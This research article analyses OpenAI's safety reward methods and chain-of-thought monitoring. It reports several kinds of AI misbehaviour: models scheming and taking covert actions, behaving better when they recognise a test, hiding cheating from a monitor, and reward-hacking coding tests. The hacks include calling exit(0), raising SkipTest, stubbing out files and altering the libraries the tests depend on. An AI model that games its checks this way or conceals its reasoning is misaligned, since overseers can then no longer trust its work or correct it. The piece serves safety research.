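The models' test results don't show whether they were trained with similar rewards. On OpenAI's more difficult set of harmful requests, o3 and o1 both gave safe responses 92% of the time, and o4-mini did so 90% of the time. Similar rewards could produce these similar scores, but so could different training, and OpenAI had also rebuilt its refusal data for o3 and o4-mini.

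### What the experiments show about the judge

Guan and colleagues tested the two training stages on a variant of o1-mini with a reduced training setup. They trained four versions, with safety data in neither stage, only in supervised fine-tuning, only in reinforcement learning, or in both. The version with safety data in both stages was much better at avoiding prohibited content, following the style guidelines and resisting jailbreaks than the version with none. The versions with safety data in only one stage scored in between.

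*Deliberative Alignment* suggests that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use its chain of thought more effectively. The results fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the judge's effect, because leaving safety data out of reinforcement learning removed both the safety-related prompts and the judge's scores for them. Testing whether this judge is better than another grader would require training on the same prompts with a different source of reward. The full safety training also made this small model refuse more harmless requests, which did not happen in every test of the released models.

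The researchers also tested a model that had no safety training but was given the specification each time it answered. It did worse than the fully trained model, and in many cases worse than the model trained only with the supervised stage. It had particular difficulty with the style guidelines. However, the comparison somewhat favours training, because the full policies were too long to include and the untrained model received only summaries.

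The most relevant evidence on the released models comes from tests of response style. The scores below measure how well each model followed OpenAI's style guidelines, where 1 is the best score.

| Type of response | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Safe completion on self-harm | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Safe completion on regulated advice | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

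The increase from 0.01 to 0.92 is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears. OpenAI trained o1 with the judge's reward and o1-preview without it, but it also changed its guidelines for safe completions between the two releases. It tested o1-preview against guidelines it had never trained that model to follow, so the low scores don't show that o1-preview failed to learn what OpenAI had taught it.

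Guan and colleagues don't report a similar change for hard refusals, where the score rose from 0.69 to 0.79. They hypothesize that the judge's reward caused this improvement, which is plausible because the judge's prompt included the style guidelines. But o1 also differed from o1-preview in other ways, and the effect may be small, since GPT-4o scored 0.72 without deliberative alignment.

On other tests, o1 had mixed results compared with o1-preview. It scored 0.88 for resisting jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, up from 0.66 for o1-preview. But its score on the difficult harmful requests fell from 0.934 to 0.90, and its score for answering harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 0.976 to 0.93. If the judge's reward explains the improvements, it may also have contributed to the declines.

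Two other experiments on versions of o1-mini concern the method as a whole. In the first, Guan and colleagues measured how often a model's chain of thought referred to the right policy. For requests that needed a safe completion, the rate was 91% with safety training and 21% without. For requests the model should refuse, the rates were 75% and 27%. Their classifier used a loose standard and would count a general remark that illegal content is not allowed as a reference to the policy on illicit content.

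The second experiment used 250 harmful requests disguised with encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A model failed a request if any of the disguises worked. The model passed 65% of the time without safety training, 95% with the full training, and 97% when the training included no encoded or non-English safety examples. The safety training therefore worked on kinds of prompts it didn't include, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the judge.

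### Rule-Based Rewards before the judge

OpenAI had previously used a different model-based reward for safety. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided a safety policy into short statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acted as the grader and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

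R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature such as the probability that a statement is true, and each w is the weight of that feature. The table applies a simplified version of the formula to three replies to the request for a forged parking permit. The scores and weights are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses (weight +1) | Judgmental (weight −0.8) | Complies (weight −1.5) | Total reward |
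|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief, polite refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| A refusal that insults the user | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Instructions for the forgery | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Mu and colleagues generated four responses of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses in the order the policy required. They labelled only 518 responses by hand and used these to refine the grader's prompts.

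In human evaluations, the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 97.1 for Rule-Based Rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. A model trained without any safety data scored 95.8, just 1.3 points below Rule-Based Rewards. The evaluation included only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal and 283 that the model should have answered.

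Mu and colleagues used short statements because they had observed that language models are more accurate when answering narrow questions than when rating a response against a large policy. Accuracy on the statements also depended on the grader's size, averaging 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest.

The judge in deliberative alignment reads a long policy and gives an overall rating, a broad task that Mu and colleagues had avoided. OpenAI probably made this change because reasoning models can work through a policy before they decide, while the earlier grader had to answer yes or no immediately. Guan and colleagues report that o1 models could often apply the policies correctly when given the text. But they didn't compare the judge with Rule-Based Rewards, so this explanation is an inference.

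OpenAI said in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to use them in future models. They may therefore have provided a safety reward for o1-preview, which did not get one from the judge model. The evidence is weak, however, because OpenAI only stated a plan and doesn't name any o-series model in the post.

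### Safe completions in GPT-5

OpenAI changed its safety reward again for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem they wanted to solve with two requests to o3 for the same technical information about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the one with more suspicious wording. Its refusal training had taught it to react to the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the information itself.

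The new reward depends on the content of the answer. For each response i, it is

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both from 0 to 1. A reward model gives s = 1 to an answer that fully complies with the policy, s = 0 to a serious or definite violation, and something in between to a borderline one. Another reward model gives a high h if the answer does what the user asked, or if it declines with a clear explanation and offers useful alternatives. Both see only the prompt and the final response. With invented scores, four answers to the fireworks question might earn these rewards:

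| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| General advice and a referral to professional standards | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A one-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The formula multiplies the scores, so helpfulness can't offset a clear violation. Rule-Based Rewards add the scores, which lets helpfulness partly make up for one. The new formula also gives little reward to a bare refusal, even when the model should refuse, whereas a reward for correct refusals would give it full marks in that case.

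To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, using a setup similar to o4-mini's. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. When the request was malicious and the answer was safe, its helpfulness score was more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. A hard refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so part of the gain reflects how OpenAI measured helpfulness.

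A separate comparison avoided this difficulty by asking outside reviewers to judge the answers without seeing OpenAI's policies. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But the two models also learned from different supervised examples, so the experiment tests the whole method, not just the formula.

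OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* confirms that the company used this training for GPT-5's reasoning and chat models. The formula is not evidence that OpenAI rewarded o1 or o3 in the same way, since Yuan and colleagues introduce it as a replacement for the reward used with those models.

### Anti-scheming training for o3 and o4-mini

In 2025, OpenAI also applied deliberative alignment beyond refusals. With Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, it trained versions of o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers measured scheming through "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

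The specification for this training was a short set of principles. The most important one prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful actions as violations, and refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply. OpenAI taught the models to read and reason about these principles before acting. The post describes the specification and the results but not how OpenAI calculated the reward, so it is better evidence about the training method than about the judge model.

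The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests used different methods, but the smaller reduction in the second suggests that the first results may overstate the benefit in ordinary use. OpenAI said it did not fully understand the difference.

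Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that later training can weaken the effect. When the researchers gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini further training on skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The model also began to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules. These were experimental versions, so the results don't show that the o3 and o4-mini in ChatGPT received the same training.

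### Following the rules or satisfying the judge

Like any grader, the judge may reward something other than what its rules require. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi was largely favourable about the method's effect on jailbreaks, but objected that OpenAI was letting the model judge its own outputs during training, because any mistake in the original setup could then become entrenched and grow. He acknowledged that people check the results afterwards, but thought they would mostly catch problems that other methods already catch.

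Guan and colleagues don't identify the judge or say that it is the model being trained. Even if they are different models, similar training could lead both to misread a rule in the same way, and the reward would then reinforce the error.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues for the method with an analogy. The occultist Aleister Crowley once tried to stop saying "I" by cutting himself with a razor each time he said it. He could train himself because he already knew when he had broken the rule, and a model clever enough to understand OpenAI's rules can likewise help to train itself. The analogy works best for rules that are easy to check. Deciding whether an answer facilitates wrongdoing is much harder than checking whether a sentence contains the word "I", and a clever judge could still be wrong about difficult cases.

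In its post about Rule-Based Rewards, OpenAI warned that moving safety checks from people to AI could reduce human oversight and amplify biases in the grader. It suggested combining the method with human feedback.

For deliberative alignment, Guan and colleagues compared automated grading with human judgement. A team of 35 trained reviewers assessed the responses of o1 and three other models to 2,100 jailbreak prompts each, with at least two people grading every response. Their results agreed with the automated ones, which is good evidence that o1's resistance to those jailbreaks was real. But for the tests on prohibited content, OpenAI relied on an automated grader with access to its policies, and that grader could have made the same mistakes as the judge.

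OpenAI replied most directly when discussing its anti-scheming training. It compared the model to a person who is punished for cheating and learns only to avoid getting caught. A model could earn perfect scores in training by behaving well whenever it expects scrutiny. OpenAI therefore taught the model principles it could apply in unfamiliar situations, then tested it in environments that other researchers had built independently. The model often quoted the principles in its reasoning, and its behaviour improved in those environments too.

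The improvement in unfamiliar environments is evidence that the model had not simply memorised what its grader rewarded in particular tasks. The quotations are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model to refer to the principles. Apollo Research also found rare cases in which a model considered the principles and acted covertly anyway, and a few in which it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

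The models' awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. After the anti-scheming training, o3's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from its chain of thought, and fewer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising a test. Ordinary training can also make models mention evaluations more often. In an experimental OpenAI run without any safety training, the share of responses that did so rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

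The researchers also tested the objection by training o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then giving it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it followed the principles in most situations, but when the researchers searched harder, they still found cases where it broke them to pursue the hidden goal. They had not trained the model to resist the anti-scheming training, and Apollo Research warns that the method might work less well on a model that knew it was in training and played along.

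## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Apollo Research and OpenAI could count how often o3 mentioned being evaluated only because they could read its reasoning. OpenAI has tried to keep that reasoning candid with a rule that graders should not score the chain of thought. It stated a version of this rule when it launched o1-preview and restated it in September 2026. OpenAI has repeated this rule more often than any other about reward design, though the wording has changed and OpenAI once broke the rule by accident.

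### What the rule first covered

In the launch post, OpenAI explained that it needed the rule for monitoring. If the chain of thought is faithful and legible, people can read it for signs that, for example, the model is manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI said it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also didn't want users to see unaligned reasoning, which is one reason it showed them a model-written summary instead. Competitive advantage was another reason, so hiding the reasoning is not evidence that OpenAI left it ungraded.

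In the same post, OpenAI called "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" an effective way to teach a model values. Doing that seems to require training some policy compliance onto the reasoning. Deliberative alignment, the method behind this claim, partly resolves the conflict by treating the reasoning differently in its two training stages.

### When the safety judge can read the reasoning

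OpenAI shows the judge model the chain of thought when filtering examples for supervised fine-tuning, but hides it during reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues say they hid it to avoid "direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning, which could encourage deceptive chains of thought.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge matters more in reinforcement learning than in filtering, because reinforcement learning compounds the selection pressure over training. A filter selects only once, from samples that already exist. If it keeps a quarter of them, no kind of reasoning can become more than four times as common in the training examples. For example, if one chain of thought in 10,000 conceals the real reason for an answer, such chains will make up at most 4 in 10,000 of the training examples, even if the judge keeps them all.

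In reinforcement learning, the model makes new attempts after every update, and the judge scores those too. As a made-up example, if each round of updates doubled the odds of a concealing chain of thought, such chains would be in the majority after 14 rounds. Real algorithms limit how much one update can change a model, but a large run contains many updates.

Filtering still puts some pressure on the chain of thought, because the model learns to imitate whole chains that the judge has approved. If the judge tended to discard chains in which the model drafted forbidden instructions before refusing, the model would see few such examples and might learn to write tidier reasoning without becoming any safer. Guan and colleagues don't report whether this happened. The pressure would also have affected o1-preview, which OpenAI trained on these supervised examples and launched with the promise about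 unaltered thoughts.

The 2024 sentence, read literally, claims more than OpenAI did. Both documents are consistent with a narrower claim, that the safety reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. OpenAI has stated this about the judge it used for o1 and o3-mini. The launch post supports the same conclusion for a reward based on user preferences. Neither document covers a grader that checks whether a mathematical step is correct.

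### An experiment that put a monitor in the reward

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *CoT Monitoring*, which gives evidence of what can happen when a reward does depend on the reasoning. According to the paper, they began with a monitor that had no effect on reward, prompting GPT-4o to look for cheating while a frontier reasoning model trained. The model in training was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, ahead of o1 and o3-mini on hard reasoning tasks.

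In the tasks described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the model received a partly finished code repository and had to make all of its tests pass, alternating between reasoning and actions such as editing files. The monitor was far better at finding attempts to cheat the tests when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only the actions.

The researchers then tested whether the monitor could also stop the cheating. They trained one agent as before and another with a lower reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. To isolate the effect of this penalty, they showed the monitor only the chain of thought.

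Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and all pass the tests. In two it solves the problem, in five it cheats and says so in its reasoning, and in one it cheats without saying so. If passing earns a reward of 1, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing. If the monitor subtracts 1 when the reasoning reveals cheating, the five open cheats earn 0 and the average falls to 0.375. The two honest solutions and the hidden cheat are each 0.625 above the average, so training makes both honest solutions and hidden cheating more likely.

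The penalty helped early on, and the agent trained with it completed more tasks without cheating than the agent trained without it. But it still learned to cheat, though less often, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating because the agent's reasoning no longer revealed it.

OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor might have caught some of these attempts if it could also have seen the agent's actions. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can stop being informative once it affects the reward, but not that every form of oversight would fail.

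OpenAI concluded that developers should avoid *strong* optimization pressure on the chain of thought, a softer position than it took in 2024. It reported that light pressure can make models more capable and better aligned, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. For products that display reasoning, it suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up the text, which gives developers one less reason to train the reasoning to look presentable.

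The drawback of this rule is that OpenAI cannot use the output of the best cheating detector in this work as reward, because that detector read the model's reasoning. OpenAI can still act on the output in other ways. For example, when researchers noticed that the model had found a widespread exploit, they fixed the faulty training environments.

In July 2025, researchers at several AI laboratories raised the same concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence, was among the paper's endorsers.

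### A separate reward for confessions

In late 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward honesty without grading the reasoning. After answering, the model writes a confession that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. The confession receives a separate reward for honesty, so an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for code that passes its tests by cheating. If an honest confession earns another 1 and a false denial earns 0, the model earns the most by admitting what it did. With a single reward that deducted points for admitted cheating, it would earn the most by keeping quiet, as in the experiment with the monitor.

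Separating the rewards gives the model less reason to hide a shortcut but does not discourage it from taking one. It also requires a grader that can recognise a false confession. If that grader also misses the cheating, a denial looks honest and receives the full reward. This work appeared after the release of o1 and o3, and is not evidence that either model was trained with such a reward.

### The accidental grading disclosed in 2026

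For a time, outsiders believed OpenAI was keeping to its rule. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing reasoning to its graders and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in preventing this. The researchers pointed out that o3 often described its intent to misbehave in its chain of thought.

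In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed the same kind of mistake. Graders had access to the chain of thought during parts of reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or Instant models. OpenAI found the problem after it built an automated system to detect such grading and applied it to past training runs.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account, which OpenAI shared in draft. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete records of attempts). The review gives the figure as 8% for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

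#### OpenAI's evidence that the grading did little harm

OpenAI compared the affected graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference. It also found the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

That score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers. A monitor model tries to detect a particular behaviour, and its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. OpenAI later added results from these tests to the system cards of several earlier models, including o3. The o3 card also gives o1's results on the tests that don't involve tools.

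OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. In other experiments, it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The amount of training it tried wasn't enough to change these properties, and all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

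The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying the models.

#### Why the evidence is incomplete

The comparison of graders could miss a small effect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If rewording a prompt changes 3% of scores, which the reviewer thought plausible, the comparison can't rule out a 1% effect from the reasoning.

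A small effect might still matter in a very large run. OpenAI treats how much computing power it uses for reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the chain of thought. That could exceed the total used in most published research on how reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

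A rare but important change might also not show up in the monitorability score. In the reviewer's hypothetical case, the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those. They would make up 15 in a million of all trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

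The reviewer put the chance that grading had suppressed such statements at about 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action. Losing evidence that the model had a bad goal would matter more, because OpenAI would want that evidence before training a successor on the model's outputs.

OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but some claims still rest on evidence it didn't share, so how reassuring the account is depends partly on trust in OpenAI. The reviewer found it reasonable assuming the unshared evidence supports OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes selective reporting.

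#### What the incident confirms about graders

The incident confirms that OpenAI used language models as graders in reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that their scores contributed to its reward. The 1.5% figure covers only the grader that received the reasoning, so it is a minimum for the share of trajectories that a model scored in the portion of training it describes. The true share could be much higher. The criteria those graders applied remain unknown.

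The incident also supports OpenAI's claim that it normally hides the reasoning from graders, since OpenAI treated the exposure as a fault and built a system to find other cases. The evidence is weaker for o1 and o3. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't name them among the affected models, but OpenAI discovered this error only by scanning old runs, so it could have missed earlier ones.

### How reward reaches the reasoning indirectly

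A grader that never sees the chain of thought can still change it. The textbook update given earlier raises or lowers the probability of the reasoning z and the answer y to a prompt x together, and the logarithm of that probability has two parts:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The reward multiplies the gradient of both the chain of thought and the answer y, even when it depends only on y. This effect is the only reason answer checks can teach a model to reason, so OpenAI couldn't remove it without giving up most of the benefit of its method.

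The same process can discourage candour. Suppose a preference grader gives low scores to answers that express doubt, and the model's answers usually express doubt when its reasoning does. Training will then make doubtful reasoning less common, even though no grader reads it. The model might instead learn to keep the doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer, but the reward doesn't require this.

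The model also uses the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so a habit learned in one can appear in the other. Redwood Research calls this spillover and notes that researchers have observed it. Similarly, the reward for a Nerdy personality spread mentions of goblins to responses unrelated to that personality.

OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, along with defects that OpenAI can no longer trace. A commenter on the review suggested that training on example reasoning might be harmful even when the source model is sound, because it could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice.

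The reviewer thought it very plausible that spillover and inheritance affect monitorability more than the accidental grading did. If so, OpenAI could follow its rule perfectly and its models' reasoning could still become less revealing.

### The rule and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

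Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write their chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Share of cases in which it followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
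| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' difficulty controlling their reasoning as a reassuring limitation, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also do so to evade a monitor. Astra wrote much less reasoning in some tests where OpenAI told it that it was being monitored. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

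OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company says preserving the ability to monitor reasoning remains a core goal of its research, but that it also needs methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

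On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the initial guidelines automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

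This version of the rule is broader than the 2024 statement, which mentioned only policy compliance and user preferences. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't score its steps for correctness, so the guideline would exclude a process reward on the chain of thought. But the guideline is an aim for future training and doesn't settle whether OpenAI used such a reward for o1 in 2024. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't clearly prevent a judge from reading the reasoning when OpenAI filters examples for supervised fine-tuning.

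The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. If the chain of thought is kept out of the reward, those graders would have to detect cheating from actions and results alone, which was harder for the monitor in 2025 than detecting it with the chain of thought.

### Other explanations for the decline

Astra's lower monitorability doesn't show that OpenAI graded its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried mainly about the precedent, and not necessarily about the design making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

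Pachocki and colleagues studied several possible influences on monitorability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well models control the reasoning they do write. Better pre-training and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

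The last two findings fit the concerns about spillover and inheritance, though the researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as OpenAI develops more intelligent systems. Eight days later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

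*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a paper from outside OpenAI, proposes a change to this rule. A further stage of training would reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The paper measures this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to evade, and the reward doesn't favour reasoning that merely looks well-behaved.

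Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, in one case by training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The result suggests that the harm in OpenAI's 2025 experiment came from what the reward penalized, and that grading the reasoning doesn't have to make it less revealing. It doesn't show that the method would work in a training run as large as OpenAI's.

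Outsiders may soon be able to check more of OpenAI's account. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. It will have access to selected training data and records of interventions in training, and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

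## What reward hacking reveals about the rewards

Apollo's report on training incentives may eventually describe what OpenAI's graders reward. For now, some of the most specific public evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. An exploit that earns a high reward passes the grader's checks without doing something the designers wanted, so those checks must have missed it.

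In the March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI added a monitor to the reward. The paper gives an example of reward hacking from 1902, when the government in Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in and people began to farm rats. Someone who knew only about the farms could infer that officials counted tails without checking whether the city had fewer rats.

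The same reasoning works for a language model if the exploit earned reward. A single attempt doesn't show that it did, but an exploit that becomes more common during training very probably scored above average.

A model can learn to exploit a grader's tests even when the grader also scores other things. In the earlier example, passing the tests earns 1 and style adds at most 0.2, so an empty program that fools the tests would still score higher than a genuine attempt that fails them. Training would reinforce the exploit despite the style score, so the exploit shows only that the tests accounted for most of the reward on that task.

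It also matters whether the exploit happened in training, where the score is the reward, or in a test of a finished model. A test score doesn't affect the model, so an exploit there shows how the tester scored the model and is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's scoring.

### Exploits that earned reward in training

The best evidence from training comes from the frontier model that OpenAI monitored for the March 2025 paper. OpenAI doesn't name the model, but Baker and colleagues describe it as "in the same family as OpenAI o1 and o3-mini". The paper came out five weeks before o3, so the model may have been o3 or an early version of it, but that is a guess. OpenAI's statements about the rewards are therefore about that model, and at most imply that o3's were similar.

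During training on the coding tasks described earlier, the model found two exploits that affected "nearly every training environment". Each task came with unit tests, short programs that check individual pieces of code.

In the first, the model's code called `exit(0)`, which ends a Python program and signals success. A bug in the environment let the model exit this way before all the tests had run. In one chain of thought, the model noted that a real solution would be hard to write and that exiting early was unnatural but might pass the tests. According to the paper, this solution "passed all unit tests and therefore received high reward".

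That sentence confirms that passing tests earned reward in this run, which could only be inferred from the other evidence about code. Baker and colleagues also write that agents in these environments "are rewarded if they can make all unit tests pass". This suggests that a program that passed nine out of ten tests earned no reward, although the wording doesn't completely rule out partial credit.

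In the second exploit, the model's code raised `SkipTest`, a signal that makes Python's testing software skip a test instead of failing it. The grader must have treated a run with skipped tests as a success.

The model also found exploits that worked only on particular problems. The second and third columns of this table are inferences from the paper's descriptions.

| Exploit | What the grader accepted | What it missed |
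|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | A run that ended without reporting a failure | Whether every test had run |
| Skipping tests | A run in which no test failed | Whether the tests had checked anything |
| Writing a stub, a placeholder that does almost nothing | The few results that the tests asked for | The rest of the feature |
| Changing a library that the tests relied on | A pass from unaltered test files | Changes to the code underneath them |
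| Decompiling a reference solution left in the environment | Working code | Where the code came from |
| Reading the expected values from the test file while the program ran | Matching values | How the program had obtained them |

In one of the more elaborate hacks, the data-analysis library pandas raised an error, so the model wrote a fake local version of the parts it needed, then deleted and stubbed 19 other files until every test passed. One of the simpler ones came in a task about a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by scoring their "fitness". The model found that the tests required a fitness of zero, so it set every fitness to zero.

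The exploits reveal a few details of the training environments. The model could read at least some of the tests that determined its reward, since it copied expected values from a test file. Some tasks came with a reference solution that OpenAI meant to remove. OpenAI normally stopped the model from editing the tests and the testing framework, but the model got around this by changing the libraries that the tests and framework depended on.

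#### How OpenAI found and fixed them

Researchers and the GPT-4o monitor found the `exit(0)` exploit at the same time, but the monitor found the `SkipTest` exploit first. Both exploits leave recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later search for them and measure what share the monitor had caught. It caught 95% when it had access to the chain of thought and 60% when it had access only to the model's actions and outputs.

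After noticing each exploit, the team patched the bugs that allowed it, and the rate of cheating dropped sharply. These patches, which OpenAI describes as manual interventions, changed what the grader would accept but did not add a penalty for cheating.

Baker and colleagues warn that if OpenAI patches only the exploits a monitor can find, training may slowly favour the ones it can't. They found no evidence of this, but said their monitors could have missed many exploits.

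In a separate experiment, the researchers made it possible for a less capable model to edit the tests but told it in the prompt not to. It soon learned that changing the tests was easier than writing the feature. The researchers counted the cheating by undoing its changes to the tests and checking whether its code still passed. The instruction did little to prevent the cheating because the model was rewarded for passing the tests whether or not it followed the instruction.

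#### Exploits against other graders

In an appendix to the paper, Baker and colleagues report that monitoring the chain of thought had been less effective against simple hacks, such as special formatting or "specific trigger phrases learned to fool a reward model". A model would learn such phrases only if a reward model had rewarded them, so OpenAI seems to have used reward models as well as tests when training at least one reasoning model. The paper doesn't specify which model this was or what the reward model was meant to measure.

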